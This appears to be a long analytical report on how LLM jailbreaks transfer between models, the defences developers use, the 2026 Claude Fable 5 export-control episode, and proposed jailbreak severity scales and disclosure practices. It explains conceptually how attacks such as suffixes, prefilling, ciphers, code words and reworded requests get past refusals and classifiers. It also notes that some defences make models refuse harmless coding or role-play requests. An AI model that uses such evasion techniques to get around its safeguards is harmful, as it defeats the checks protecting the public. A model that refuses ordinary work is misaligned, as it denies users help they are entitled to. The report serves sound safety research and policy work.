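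Other attacks have reportedly worked on both models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It also mentions an alleged, narrower cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, after which the US government had access to the model temporarily shut down. A zero in FAR.AI's table therefore means only that a fixed set of fairly simple attacks failed, as the researchers stress.

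### Different attacks, different rankings

Experts who can adapt their attacks have broken even the better-defended systems. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said that testers at the UK AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks for every leading system they examined. The time they needed ranged from minutes to hours, and for some models it rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. The testers used the same kind of search on each system but could write a different attack for each, so their results show how hard the systems are to break and don't measure transfer.

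In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how AI models behave as agents. According to iAfrica, a news site that summarised TechCrunch's reporting, prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from Nvidia. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.16% for Gemini and 17% for Nemotron. iAfrica doesn't say whether both models faced the same attack text, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often attacks transfer between models.

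Google's place in these rankings changed between July and December. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two weaker models in FAR.AI's test, but Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best in Gray Swan's. Google may have improved its safeguards, but the tests also measure different things. An agent that ignores instructions hidden in an email might still help a user who asks for something harmful.

Even within one set of tests, results depend on the type of attack. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026), a report from another company that sells AI security products, compared attacks made in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. One type's success rate was about 35 percentage points higher on Amazon's Nova Lite, while the other's was about 55 points higher on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A model that resists one type of attack may therefore be among the weaker ones against another.

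In an interview summarised in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said that gibberish suffixes still work, but that those tuned on open-weight models now transfer less well to commercial ones because companies' training methods have diverged. His account fits the low success rates of suffixes from Qwen3 on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The summary includes no measurements, and better filters could also explain the decline.

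### Filters in front of the model

Timm and colleagues also recorded how often each service rejected requests that contained no jailbreak before the model began to respond. Claude Fable 5's service rejected all of them. The table shows the share that the other three services rejected, averaged over the two sets of requests, alongside the second estimate of what a universal jailbreak would cost.

| Area | Grok 4.5: rejected | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: rejected | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | GPT-5.6 Sol: rejected |
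|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | 82% | none found | 99% | none found | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 | 88% |

Biology is the only area in which the services for Grok and Gemini rejected most requests, and the only one without a universal jailbreak for either. Filters probably stopped attacks that would otherwise have worked. If so, when an attack fails on Gemini in biology but succeeds in chemistry, the difference reflects where Google placed its filters more than how the language model would respond.

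The judge may also have contributed to the result for biology, because it missed a third of the real jailbreaks there, more than in any other area. If those misses were spread evenly across attacks, even an attack that worked on every biology request would have a measured success rate of only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. They can't have been spread quite that evenly, because ten attacks passed the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal biology jailbreaks doesn't mean that no attack obtained dangerous answers.

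GPT-5.6 Sol's service rejected only about 1% of the plain chemistry requests before they reached the model, yet no attack was universal against it in chemistry. Its protection in that area must come mostly from something other than input filters, such as trained refusals or checks on the model's responses. The plain requests didn't test Claude Fable 5's underlying model, because none of them reached it.

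A product may also pass a question to a different model. Gleave said that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service treated it as a biology question and handed it to a version of Claude Opus. A tester who sent a harmful biology request through the same product might record an answer from Opus as a result for Fable.

These combined results are the relevant ones for someone deciding whether to use a product or trying to misuse it, but they are much less useful for testing theories of transfer. When the same text succeeds on Grok and fails on Claude, an outsider often can't tell whether Claude's model detected the attack or never received it.

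## 2024 to 2026: what a patch to one model fixes, and broader defences

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can block that exact text, train its system against the technique, or try to remove the weakness the technique exploits. Removing the weakness would also stop attacks nobody has found yet, but it is by far the hardest option.

### Texts, techniques and weaknesses

Suppose a story about a retired spy gets one company's chatbot to answer harmful requests, and the same text works on two competitors' chatbots. The table shows what each patch would achieve if only the first company applied it.

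| Patch | Reworded stories | The company's next model | Competitors' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the text | Many still work | Protected if the filter stays in place | Still vulnerable, but a competitor that receives the text can block it too |
| Train against the technique | Most fail if they resemble the training examples | Protected if the company repeats the training or keeps the trained classifier | Still vulnerable, but a competitor can train on the same examples |
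| Remove the weakness | All fail | Protected if the company uses the same training method again | Still vulnerable until they adopt the method |

A filter for known jailbreak wording is quick to build and rarely blocks other prompts, but small rewordings can get past it. They often got past the filter that OpenAI apparently added to GPT-3.5 in November 2023.

Training a model against a jailbreak technique covers more wordings, but it can also make the model refuse harmless questions, as Claude v1.3 did when they were asked inside a familiar role play.

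If Wei's team was right in 2023, the underlying weaknesses come from methods that the whole industry uses, so competitors' models probably have them too. People can pass a jailbreak around as plain text and try it on other companies' models, but those companies get a patch only if its developer shares it or they work it out themselves.

### Learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers expect new jailbreaks and concentrate on blocking each technique soon after it appears. They tested how much a defence can learn from one example of each of six techniques, including PAIR, ciphers and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a chatbot complying.

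For each technique, a language model summarised how the example worked and wrote imitations of it for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 in all. The researchers then trained a classifier, starting from Meta's open-weight Llama Guard 2, on these imitations and ordinary conversations. They used the trained classifier to check prompts before they reached GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B or a 7B model from Mistral.

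The researchers tested the updated classifier on new prompts that used the same techniques and on variants it had not seen. For ciphers, the familiar versions used shifted letters or numeric character codes, and the unseen variant used Morse code. Averaged over the three chatbots, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the familiar versions and by 93.6% on the unseen variants, which leaves about one success for every 16 before the update.

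Peng's team also had a language model write text patterns that matched the known jailbreaks and their imitations. Filtering with these patterns cut the success of the familiar versions more than fifteenfold, but the filter lost much more of its effect on unseen variants than the trained classifier did. One would expect this, because the filter blocks particular texts while the classifier is trained against a technique.

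Much of the trained classifier's protection came from the imitations. Without them, attacks on it succeeded 12% of the time across both sets of tests, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of them. The classifier also blocked few extra harmless prompts, although this is probably partly because its training conversations came from the same public collection as the test ones.

The researchers fixed the unseen variants in advance, so nobody was adjusting prompts to get past the updated classifier. They also didn't test a completely new technique. The method assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and that the first few successes do little damage. Peng and colleagues accept that the method may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious harm. A developer may also never see a jailbreak that people use only on a competitor's product.

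### Refusals that depend on the first few words

One well-supported candidate for the weakness that defences need to remove is that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi and colleagues, compared the raw and safety-trained versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 and found that safety training often has most of its effect on the first few output tokens.

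Suppose safety training makes each of the first three tokens of a harmful answer 100 times less likely and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole answer then becomes 100³, or a million, times less likely. But if an attacker gets those three tokens into the response some other way, the rest of the answer is as likely as it was before safety training.

Some services and all open-weight models let users write the start of the response, which is called prefilling. Shallow safety training offers little protection against it. GCG's suffixes exploit the same weakness less directly, because the search optimizes only for an agreeable opening. The finding also helps explain transfer, because it covers models that Google and Meta trained separately. Two companies that both teach refusal mainly through opening phrases will produce models with the same weakness, even if they share no data.

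Safety training that reaches deeper into a response seems possible. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference optimisation with a version that organises the training into stages, measuring how strongly each suppressed every token of 200 unsafe responses. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with staged training. The models trained in stages also resisted prefilling better. Since ordinary training still had some effect on these later tokens, "shallow" means that most of its effect is on the early ones.

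Internal signs of harm may also persist after a model has begun to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted responses at various points and inserted the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A simple classifier could tell harmful responses from harmless ones much more easily using the activations at these inserted tokens than using those at the last token the model had written. The separation became clearer as the response went on.

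This fits Zhao's finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. A developer could use the remaining sign of harm to stop a response partway through.

### Circuit breakers

In 2024, Andy Zou and other researchers, several of whom had worked on GCG, proposed circuit breakers, a method for stopping a model partway through a harmful answer. It changes the activations that lead to harmful text, regardless of the prompt.

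The training compares the model's activations with those of a frozen copy of the original. It rewards activations that point in a different direction from the copy's on harmful text and stay close to the copy's on harmless text. In a model with only two activations, a harmful passage might produce (3, 4) before training and (4, −3) after. The cosine between them is (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / 25 = 0, so later layers no longer receive the pattern needed to continue the passage, and the output should break down.

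If this worked perfectly, it would stop role plays, ciphers and suffixes, because they all have to end in harmful text. It would still protect only one model, because each model develops its own internal coordinates. Another developer would have to repeat the training and could not just copy the changed activations.

Circuit breakers made models harder to attack, but Peng and colleagues report that people publicly broke the method within hours of its release. The training had probably shifted the model's activations for harmful text that resembled the training examples, but did not block other ways of eliciting the same content. If so, the method was closer to very broad training against known harmful outputs than to removing the weakness.

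### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic put much of its protection outside the chatbot. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained separate models to check the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

Work on the classifiers started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list is meant to stop the classifiers from blocking everything that mentions chemistry.

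A model without refusal training then wrote requests and responses for each item on both lists. The researchers varied these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques. They also had a language model generate further attacks, and added harmless conversations written by contractors.

One classifier checks the prompt, and a second estimates, after each token the chatbot writes, whether the finished response will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the service cuts the response off, so the user may receive only a harmless beginning. The input classifier also learns to block prompts that set up a code, because a classifier that checks only the response might miss harmful content written in that code.

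Sharma's team tested the classifiers on jailbreaks that used techniques they had kept out of the training examples. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its ordinary safety training, and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

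People had less success against an earlier prototype. Anthropic invited 405 participants, about 183 of whom were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten harmful questions. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had submitted one that drew answers to all ten in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result doesn't show how well the later version, which used less compute and refused less, would have resisted the same attempts.

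Later tests found gaps. In February 2025, The Decoder reported that someone had passed all eight levels of a public challenge within six days, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages. Nobody had by then passed every level with a single universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 successor

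*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past the original design. Some scattered a request across harmless-looking parts of a longer text. Others had the chatbot answer in code words or metaphors, so the response looked innocent to a classifier without access to the prompt. These attacks made the chatbot's answers worse by very different amounts. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, relative losses (or "jailbreak taxes") of about 56% and 34%.

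The first change was to check the response together with the prompt, because code words are easier to spot beside the instructions that introduced them. The resulting "exchange classifier" cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers, so Cunningham's team added a smaller classifier that checks everything and passes only suspicious conversations, about 10% of traffic, to the larger one. A false alarm from the small classifier only leads to a second check, so it can be very sensitive without annoying users.

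The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the activations from every layer of the chatbot. The chatbot has to compute those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd token would not trigger it. In use, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determined whether the response was blocked.

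To compare the versions, Anthropic had people try to get each one to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of the questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| Version | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
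|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The tests also used different chatbots, and some used different questions and rewards.

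Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But their own version of the old pair refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the difference seems to come from the set-up or the way of measuring rather than the new design.

No participant found an attack that made the final version answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Experts working separately from the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two outside classifiers, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

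### Can safeguards inside the model ever be enough?

A distillation experiment by Angell and colleagues suggests that an attacker can build a better stand-in for a closed model by training another model on its harmless answers, which the developer has no reason to withhold. They argue that strengthening the closed model's own refusals can't fix this, because the problem lies in how models represent their inputs, and they recommend outside classifiers such as Anthropic's.

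The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion, because a stand-in only helps find weaknesses that the closed model has. If better training removed some of them, a perfect copy would lack them too.

Attackers can also try to copy an outside classifier by training a substitute model on its labels, as Papernot did with other models. Each time a service blocks a request, it reveals how its safeguards labelled that input.

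Outside classifiers are not immune to transfer, but they do have advantages. An attacker needs a single text that both makes the chatbot answer and gets past the checks. An output classifier is particularly hard to attack because the attacker can influence its input only through what the chatbot writes. Angell and colleagues add that a classifier doesn't have to balance helpfulness against safety while composing an answer, and that judging a finished answer may be easier than writing a safe one.

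A classifier is also easier to update. A developer can retrain it without changing the chatbot, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and can keep it when the chatbot changes. Anthropic's experiments already used classifiers built from one Claude model to guard another.

### Classifiers that miss the same attacks

A second layer of defence adds less protection the more it fails on the same attacks as the first. Suppose each of two classifiers misses 5% of jailbreaks. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of jailbreaks get past both. If they always miss the same jailbreaks, 5% still get through.

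Cunningham's team tested a version of this on about 7,000 conversations in which people tried to get information about weapons. They compared two outside classifiers of different sizes with a probe on the guarded chatbot's activations. The two classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with those of the larger classifier. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped noticeably more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

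All three safeguards were trained on much the same examples, so shared training data doesn't by itself make safeguards fail together. The outside classifiers had more in common, since both were fine-tuned language models that read the conversation as text. Any two good classifiers would agree to some extent, because some conversations were more harmful than others. The researchers also chose the weights for each combination using the test conversations, which slightly inflates the results for all of them.

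This was a test within one company, but it suggests that if several developers write similar rules, generate their examples with similar models and fine-tune similar classifiers, a prompt that gets past one developer's filters may get past the others'. Developers who all start from the same open-weight classifier would be even more exposed, since an attacker could download it and test prompts on it.

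A probe is less like the outside classifiers but depends on the chatbot it guards, so an attack that changes the chatbot's activations might both disable its refusal and cause the probe to miss the attack. That won't always happen, since some of the jailbreaks in Zhao's tests left the harmfulness signal largely intact. The developer also has to train a new probe for each new model.

### Letting a small model answer first

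In May 2026, Cai and colleagues proposed using transfer as a defence. If a jailbreak for a large model often works on a small one too, a service can first run the prompt through a small "draft" model and check its output. The service sends the prompt to the large model only if the drafts look safe.

In the main tests, the small draft model wrote 20 responses to each prompt, and Llama Guard 2 labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The system blocked the prompt if more than 15% of the responses, or at least four of the 20, were unsafe. Because harmless prompts produced almost no unsafe responses, the system could detect a jailbreak that worked on the draft model only some of the time.

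The draft models had only about 125 and 135 million parameters, and they protected three models with 14 to 72 billion. Cai's team compared the system with two other ways of using the same Llama Guard 2. The drafts reduced the number of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% compared with having Llama Guard check only the prompt. When Llama Guard checked the large model's full response instead, rejecting an attack took from 8.8 seconds to more than five minutes, depending on the model. The draft system took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds.

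Results varied widely around the average. With the smaller draft model, the reduction was 57% for GCG suffixes but less than 8% for AutoDAN prompts. This gap matches how well each attack transferred from the large models to the small ones. GCG's transfer rates reached 88% for some model pairs, while most of AutoDAN's were below 20%.

On average, the draft system missed 17.4% fewer jailbreaks than checking the full response did, but the standard deviation was 44.7 percentage points. No reduction can exceed 100%, so a spread that wide means the draft system missed more jailbreaks than the full-response check in some settings.

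The defence doesn't require the small and large models to have the same weaknesses. One of the draft models, OPT-125M, is a text generator that Meta released in 2022 without training it to refuse. It is useful here because it will continue harmful text whether or not the prompt contains a jailbreak. Much of the "transfer" in these tests may therefore show only that the draft models are very easy to break.

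The more serious problem is that the defence relies on a small model to interpret the request, and weaker models often can't decode ciphers. A draft model hundreds of times smaller would probably write harmless nonsense in response to many encoded requests, and the system would then pass those requests to a model capable of answering them. Cai's team didn't test ciphers. They argue that attackers would find it hard to mislead the draft model because it divides text into tokens differently, but that difference matters mostly for suffixes.

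False alarms could also limit its use. The system accepted 98% of harmless prompts, the same share as Llama Guard when it checked only the prompt. Wrongly blocking 2% of harmless prompts would mean many false alarms for a service with millions of users, although the test prompts may not resemble real traffic.

### Why old attacks make a defence look better

Many defences look strong in the papers that introduce them because researchers test them with attacks made for another model, or for the same model before it had the defence. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that many published defences failed once attackers adapted to them.

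A transferred attack was selected for working on the source model, not for avoiding the new defence. If the defence blocks it, this shows that old attacks don't happen to avoid the defence, but it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to find one that does.

Suppose a defence blocks 950 of 1,000 old jailbreaks, so 5% still work. An attacker with access to the defended system can also test new versions. If each has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An attacker who learns from each refusal should need fewer attempts.

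Anthropic's 2025 classifiers reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks to less than 5%. When people attacked a similar pair of classifiers directly for the 2026 study, they found four attacks that got the model to answer all eight weapons questions in half the detail of an unguarded model. By the attackers' own estimates, each attack took an average of 27 hours. The classifiers made attacks much harder, but universal jailbreaks were still possible, which a reader might not realise from the 5% figure alone.

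Sharma and colleagues similarly warned that one of their own results might not be representative. They replayed a sample of the prompts from the human attack programme against an improved version of the classifiers, which did even better than the prototype. But nobody had written those prompts to attack the improved version.

Attackers also change their approach when they know what defence they face. None of the successful reports in Anthropic's first programme used the well-known universal jailbreaks that worked on unguarded models. The best participants mostly reworded questions until they seemed harmless, or obtained very long answers that earned points from the automated judge. A test made up of older jailbreaks would have missed both approaches.

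Fixed attacks are still useful for comparing products, as FAR.AI did, because every system faces the same test. Transferred attacks can also expose a defence that only makes it harder to search for attacks on the model directly, as they did with one of Papernot's image classifiers. A developer needs to test a defence against both transferred attacks and attackers who adapt to it, and judge it by whichever succeeds more often.

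## 2026: reporting and rating jailbreaks across developers

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a patch by one company leaves the others exposed. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release, says that an attacker refused by one model "can simply move to the next one". The template described in *from safety research prompt to cross model universal* took two to three hours to get working reliably on one model, then worked without retuning on three of the four leading models of the time. Reporting it to only one of those three developers would have protected at most a third of the affected models.

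### What a late report costs

Suppose a researcher finds a technique that works on three companies' models, and each company takes three days to block it after hearing about it. If all three hear on the first day, each model is exposed for three days, for a total of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 model-days. If the researcher tells only the first company, and the other two learn of it too late to patch before day 30, the total is 3 + 30 + 30 = 63 model-days.

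The late reports account for 54 of those 63 model-days. If the first company patched in one day instead of three, it would save only two model-days. If the other two companies received their reports after a week and patched on day 10, the total would fall to 23.

This calculation weights all models equally, although one may have far more users or be far more capable than another. It also counts days on which an attack could succeed, and if nobody else knows the technique, 63 such days may pass without harm. Telling the other two companies saves days only if the technique transfers to their models.

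### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a single reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of a commercial model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's findings, Fable refused to review code for security problems but agreed to fix it, which required finding the flaws (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

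Amazon called government officials on the evening of June 11. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also contacted the administration that evening or the next morning. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

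Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It said other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 were among the less capable models that could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight models it listed for the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration as Fable.

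### The same ability or the same jailbreak

Anthropic's comparison shows that other models had the same ability, but not that the jailbreak transferred to them. Testing transfer would require sending each model both the plain request that Fable refused and the reworded one that Fable answered.

| Plain request | Reworded request | What this shows about the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Answers | It has the ability, and there is no refusal to get past |
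| Refuses | Answers | The jailbreak transfers |
| Refuses | Refuses | Its safeguards stop this wording |
| Tries and fails | Tries and fails | It lacks the ability |

According to Anthropic's June statement, the other models needed no bypass, which places them in the first row. If so, their developers have no jailbreak to patch, although they might decide that their models should refuse more. If the models belonged in the second row, their developers would have a jailbreak to patch and a reason to want Amazon's report.

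Public accounts of the case sometimes blur this difference. Axios reports that Anthropic told officials the jailbreak "could be achieved with other models", which sounds like transfer. An open letter against the export controls, signed by about 100 security professionals, also relied on shared ability. According to Kahn, the letter said that GPT-5.5, Kimi and other Claude models could do similar code reviews.

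A jailbreak of Fable adds little harm if an attacker can get the same help from GPT-5.5 just by asking. But Anthropic ran the model comparisons itself, and they covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. They can't show what a more persistent attacker might have obtained with the same technique.

### The government's case

That uncertainty was central to the government's position. Fable and Mythos shared an underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from abilities that, by Anthropic's account, exceed those of every other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Officials could reasonably worry that a bypass that had so far exposed minor flaws might later expose serious ones. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. On this view, weaker models' ability to find the same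 flaws didn't settle how dangerous the bypass was.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the government had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Sacks's account, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), the government then reluctantly imposed the controls and wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. He argued that it was hard not to consider a way around a cyberweapon's safeguards serious.

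The government and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) reports that officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of requests for cooperation. A person familiar with Anthropic told her that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. She also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence there was for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned it when they talked.

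The published evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the technique obtained. Moussouris's description also suggests that it did not unlock Mythos's most powerful abilities, although she reviewed the findings at Anthropic's request. Whether the model should have stayed online while people investigated depends on how much risk is acceptable when a bypass is real but its limits are unknown. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

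### The patch and its price

Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick citing an evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks." Fable returned on July 1.

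The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the problem would make the model less useful to defenders. She argued that nobody could meaningfully fix it, because defenders also need a model that repairs insecure code.

When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, the service sends it to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that this model, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so someone who tries Amazon's technique may still get much the same help from a weaker model. Rerouting requests this way makes sense if the aim is to protect the abilities that only Mythos has, but it does much less to stop attackers from finding ordinary flaws.

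### Three ways to rate a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of a common measure of severity, which left governments with no agreed standard for when to act. In July 2026, it published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

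The draft scores a jailbreak on four properties. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Breadth is how many tasks, targets or types of attack it works on. The other two are how easily an attacker could obtain the technique and how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets an overall rating of 0. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum rating, which a reviewer can raise but not lower.

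The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar framework in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the framework scores capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from 0 to 3. Capability scope ranges from 0, for a jailbreak that works for only one action or target, to 3, for one that works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. The Forum advised against relying on the framework yet and invited comments until December 21.

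Neither set of four scores measures how many models or developers a jailbreak affects. "Breadth" in Anthropic's draft and "scope" in the Forum's framework both concern what an attacker can do with one jailbroken model, so they are closer to universality than to transfer. Kumari's *Explained* lists the same four factors for the Forum's framework and mentions no count of affected models.

0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, does count them. The formula in its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* is

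score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30S + 0.30F),

where V is the share of tested developers whose models the jailbreak affects, M the share of tested models, S the share of harmful subjects it works on and F the average quality of the answers, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five developers and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces answers of 80% quality. It scores 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

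The same jailbreak would score 5.05 if it affected only one developer and one model, and 8.4 if it affected all five developers and all ten models. Neither of the other two systems adjusts its score for the number of developers and models affected.

| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum 1.0 | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Breadth | Capability scope | Share of subjects |
| Affected models and developers | Not scored | Not scored | Up to 4 of 10 points |
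| Same help available elsewhere | Lowers the rating, to zero if there is no gain | Lowers the rating | No effect |

### When transfer lowers the rating

It makes sense to rate a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools, because the same model output can help an attacker at one time and not at another. Anthropic's draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have received a high rating, since the draft assumes that no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that makes a model find it today rates zero, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it.

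The comparison can go wrong, however, if the help is available elsewhere only because the same jailbreak works there too. Suppose five companies' models can do a dangerous task that no other tool can do, all five normally refuse, and one technique jailbreaks them all. The first company to investigate gives the jailbreak a high rating. When it learns that the technique also works on the other four models, it may decide that attackers can already get the same help from them, and lower its rating for capability gain to zero. If the other four companies reason the same way, all five rate the jailbreak at zero, although the help would disappear if they all blocked it.

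Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with "comparable publicly deployed resources", but it's unclear whether these include another model that attackers must jailbreak first. The draft gives reviewers general discretion to raise a jailbreak's level, which they could use when it affects many companies, but it doesn't list transfer as a reason.

Raters would do better to compare a jailbreak with the help attackers would still have if every affected developer blocked it. By that standard, Fable's jailbreak would still rate low if Anthropic's tests are right, because the other models found the flaws without a bypass. The invented jailbreak would rate high at all five companies. The number of affected models could then appear beside the severity rating to help readers judge who needs to know.

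0DIN's formula has the opposite problem because it makes no deduction for freely available help, so a technique that gets many models to give detailed but common advice can score well. The number of affected models can also rise simply because some are easy to break. 0DIN partly accounts for this by accepting only jailbreaks that affect at least one model other than xAI's Grok, Mistral's models and Cohere's Command R, which it considers too prone to breaking their own rules.

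### Where a finder can send a report

A rating helps only if the finding reaches the companies it affects. Computer security researchers commonly use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the affected companies privately, allow a limited time for a fix and then publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, argue that AI companies have no adequate equivalent. Both have reported jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, so they know the subject but also have a stake in it.

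They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies ran bounty programmes that required participants to be accepted and to sign a confidentiality agreement. Those agreements don't clearly allow a participant to tell a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. In the invented case with three models, a participant could report to the first company on day 0 and then not know whether they could legally warn the other two.

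Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address instead. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade reports on their own products, often by unpublished criteria. A company that advertises its models' resistance to jailbreaks has a reason to play down a successful one. It may also fear that a written record of a known danger will help someone sue it. The new severity scales partly address this criticism because their criteria are public, but the conflict of interest remains if developers still assign the scores. Anthropic drafted its scale just after a dispute in which a low rating would have helped its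 case.

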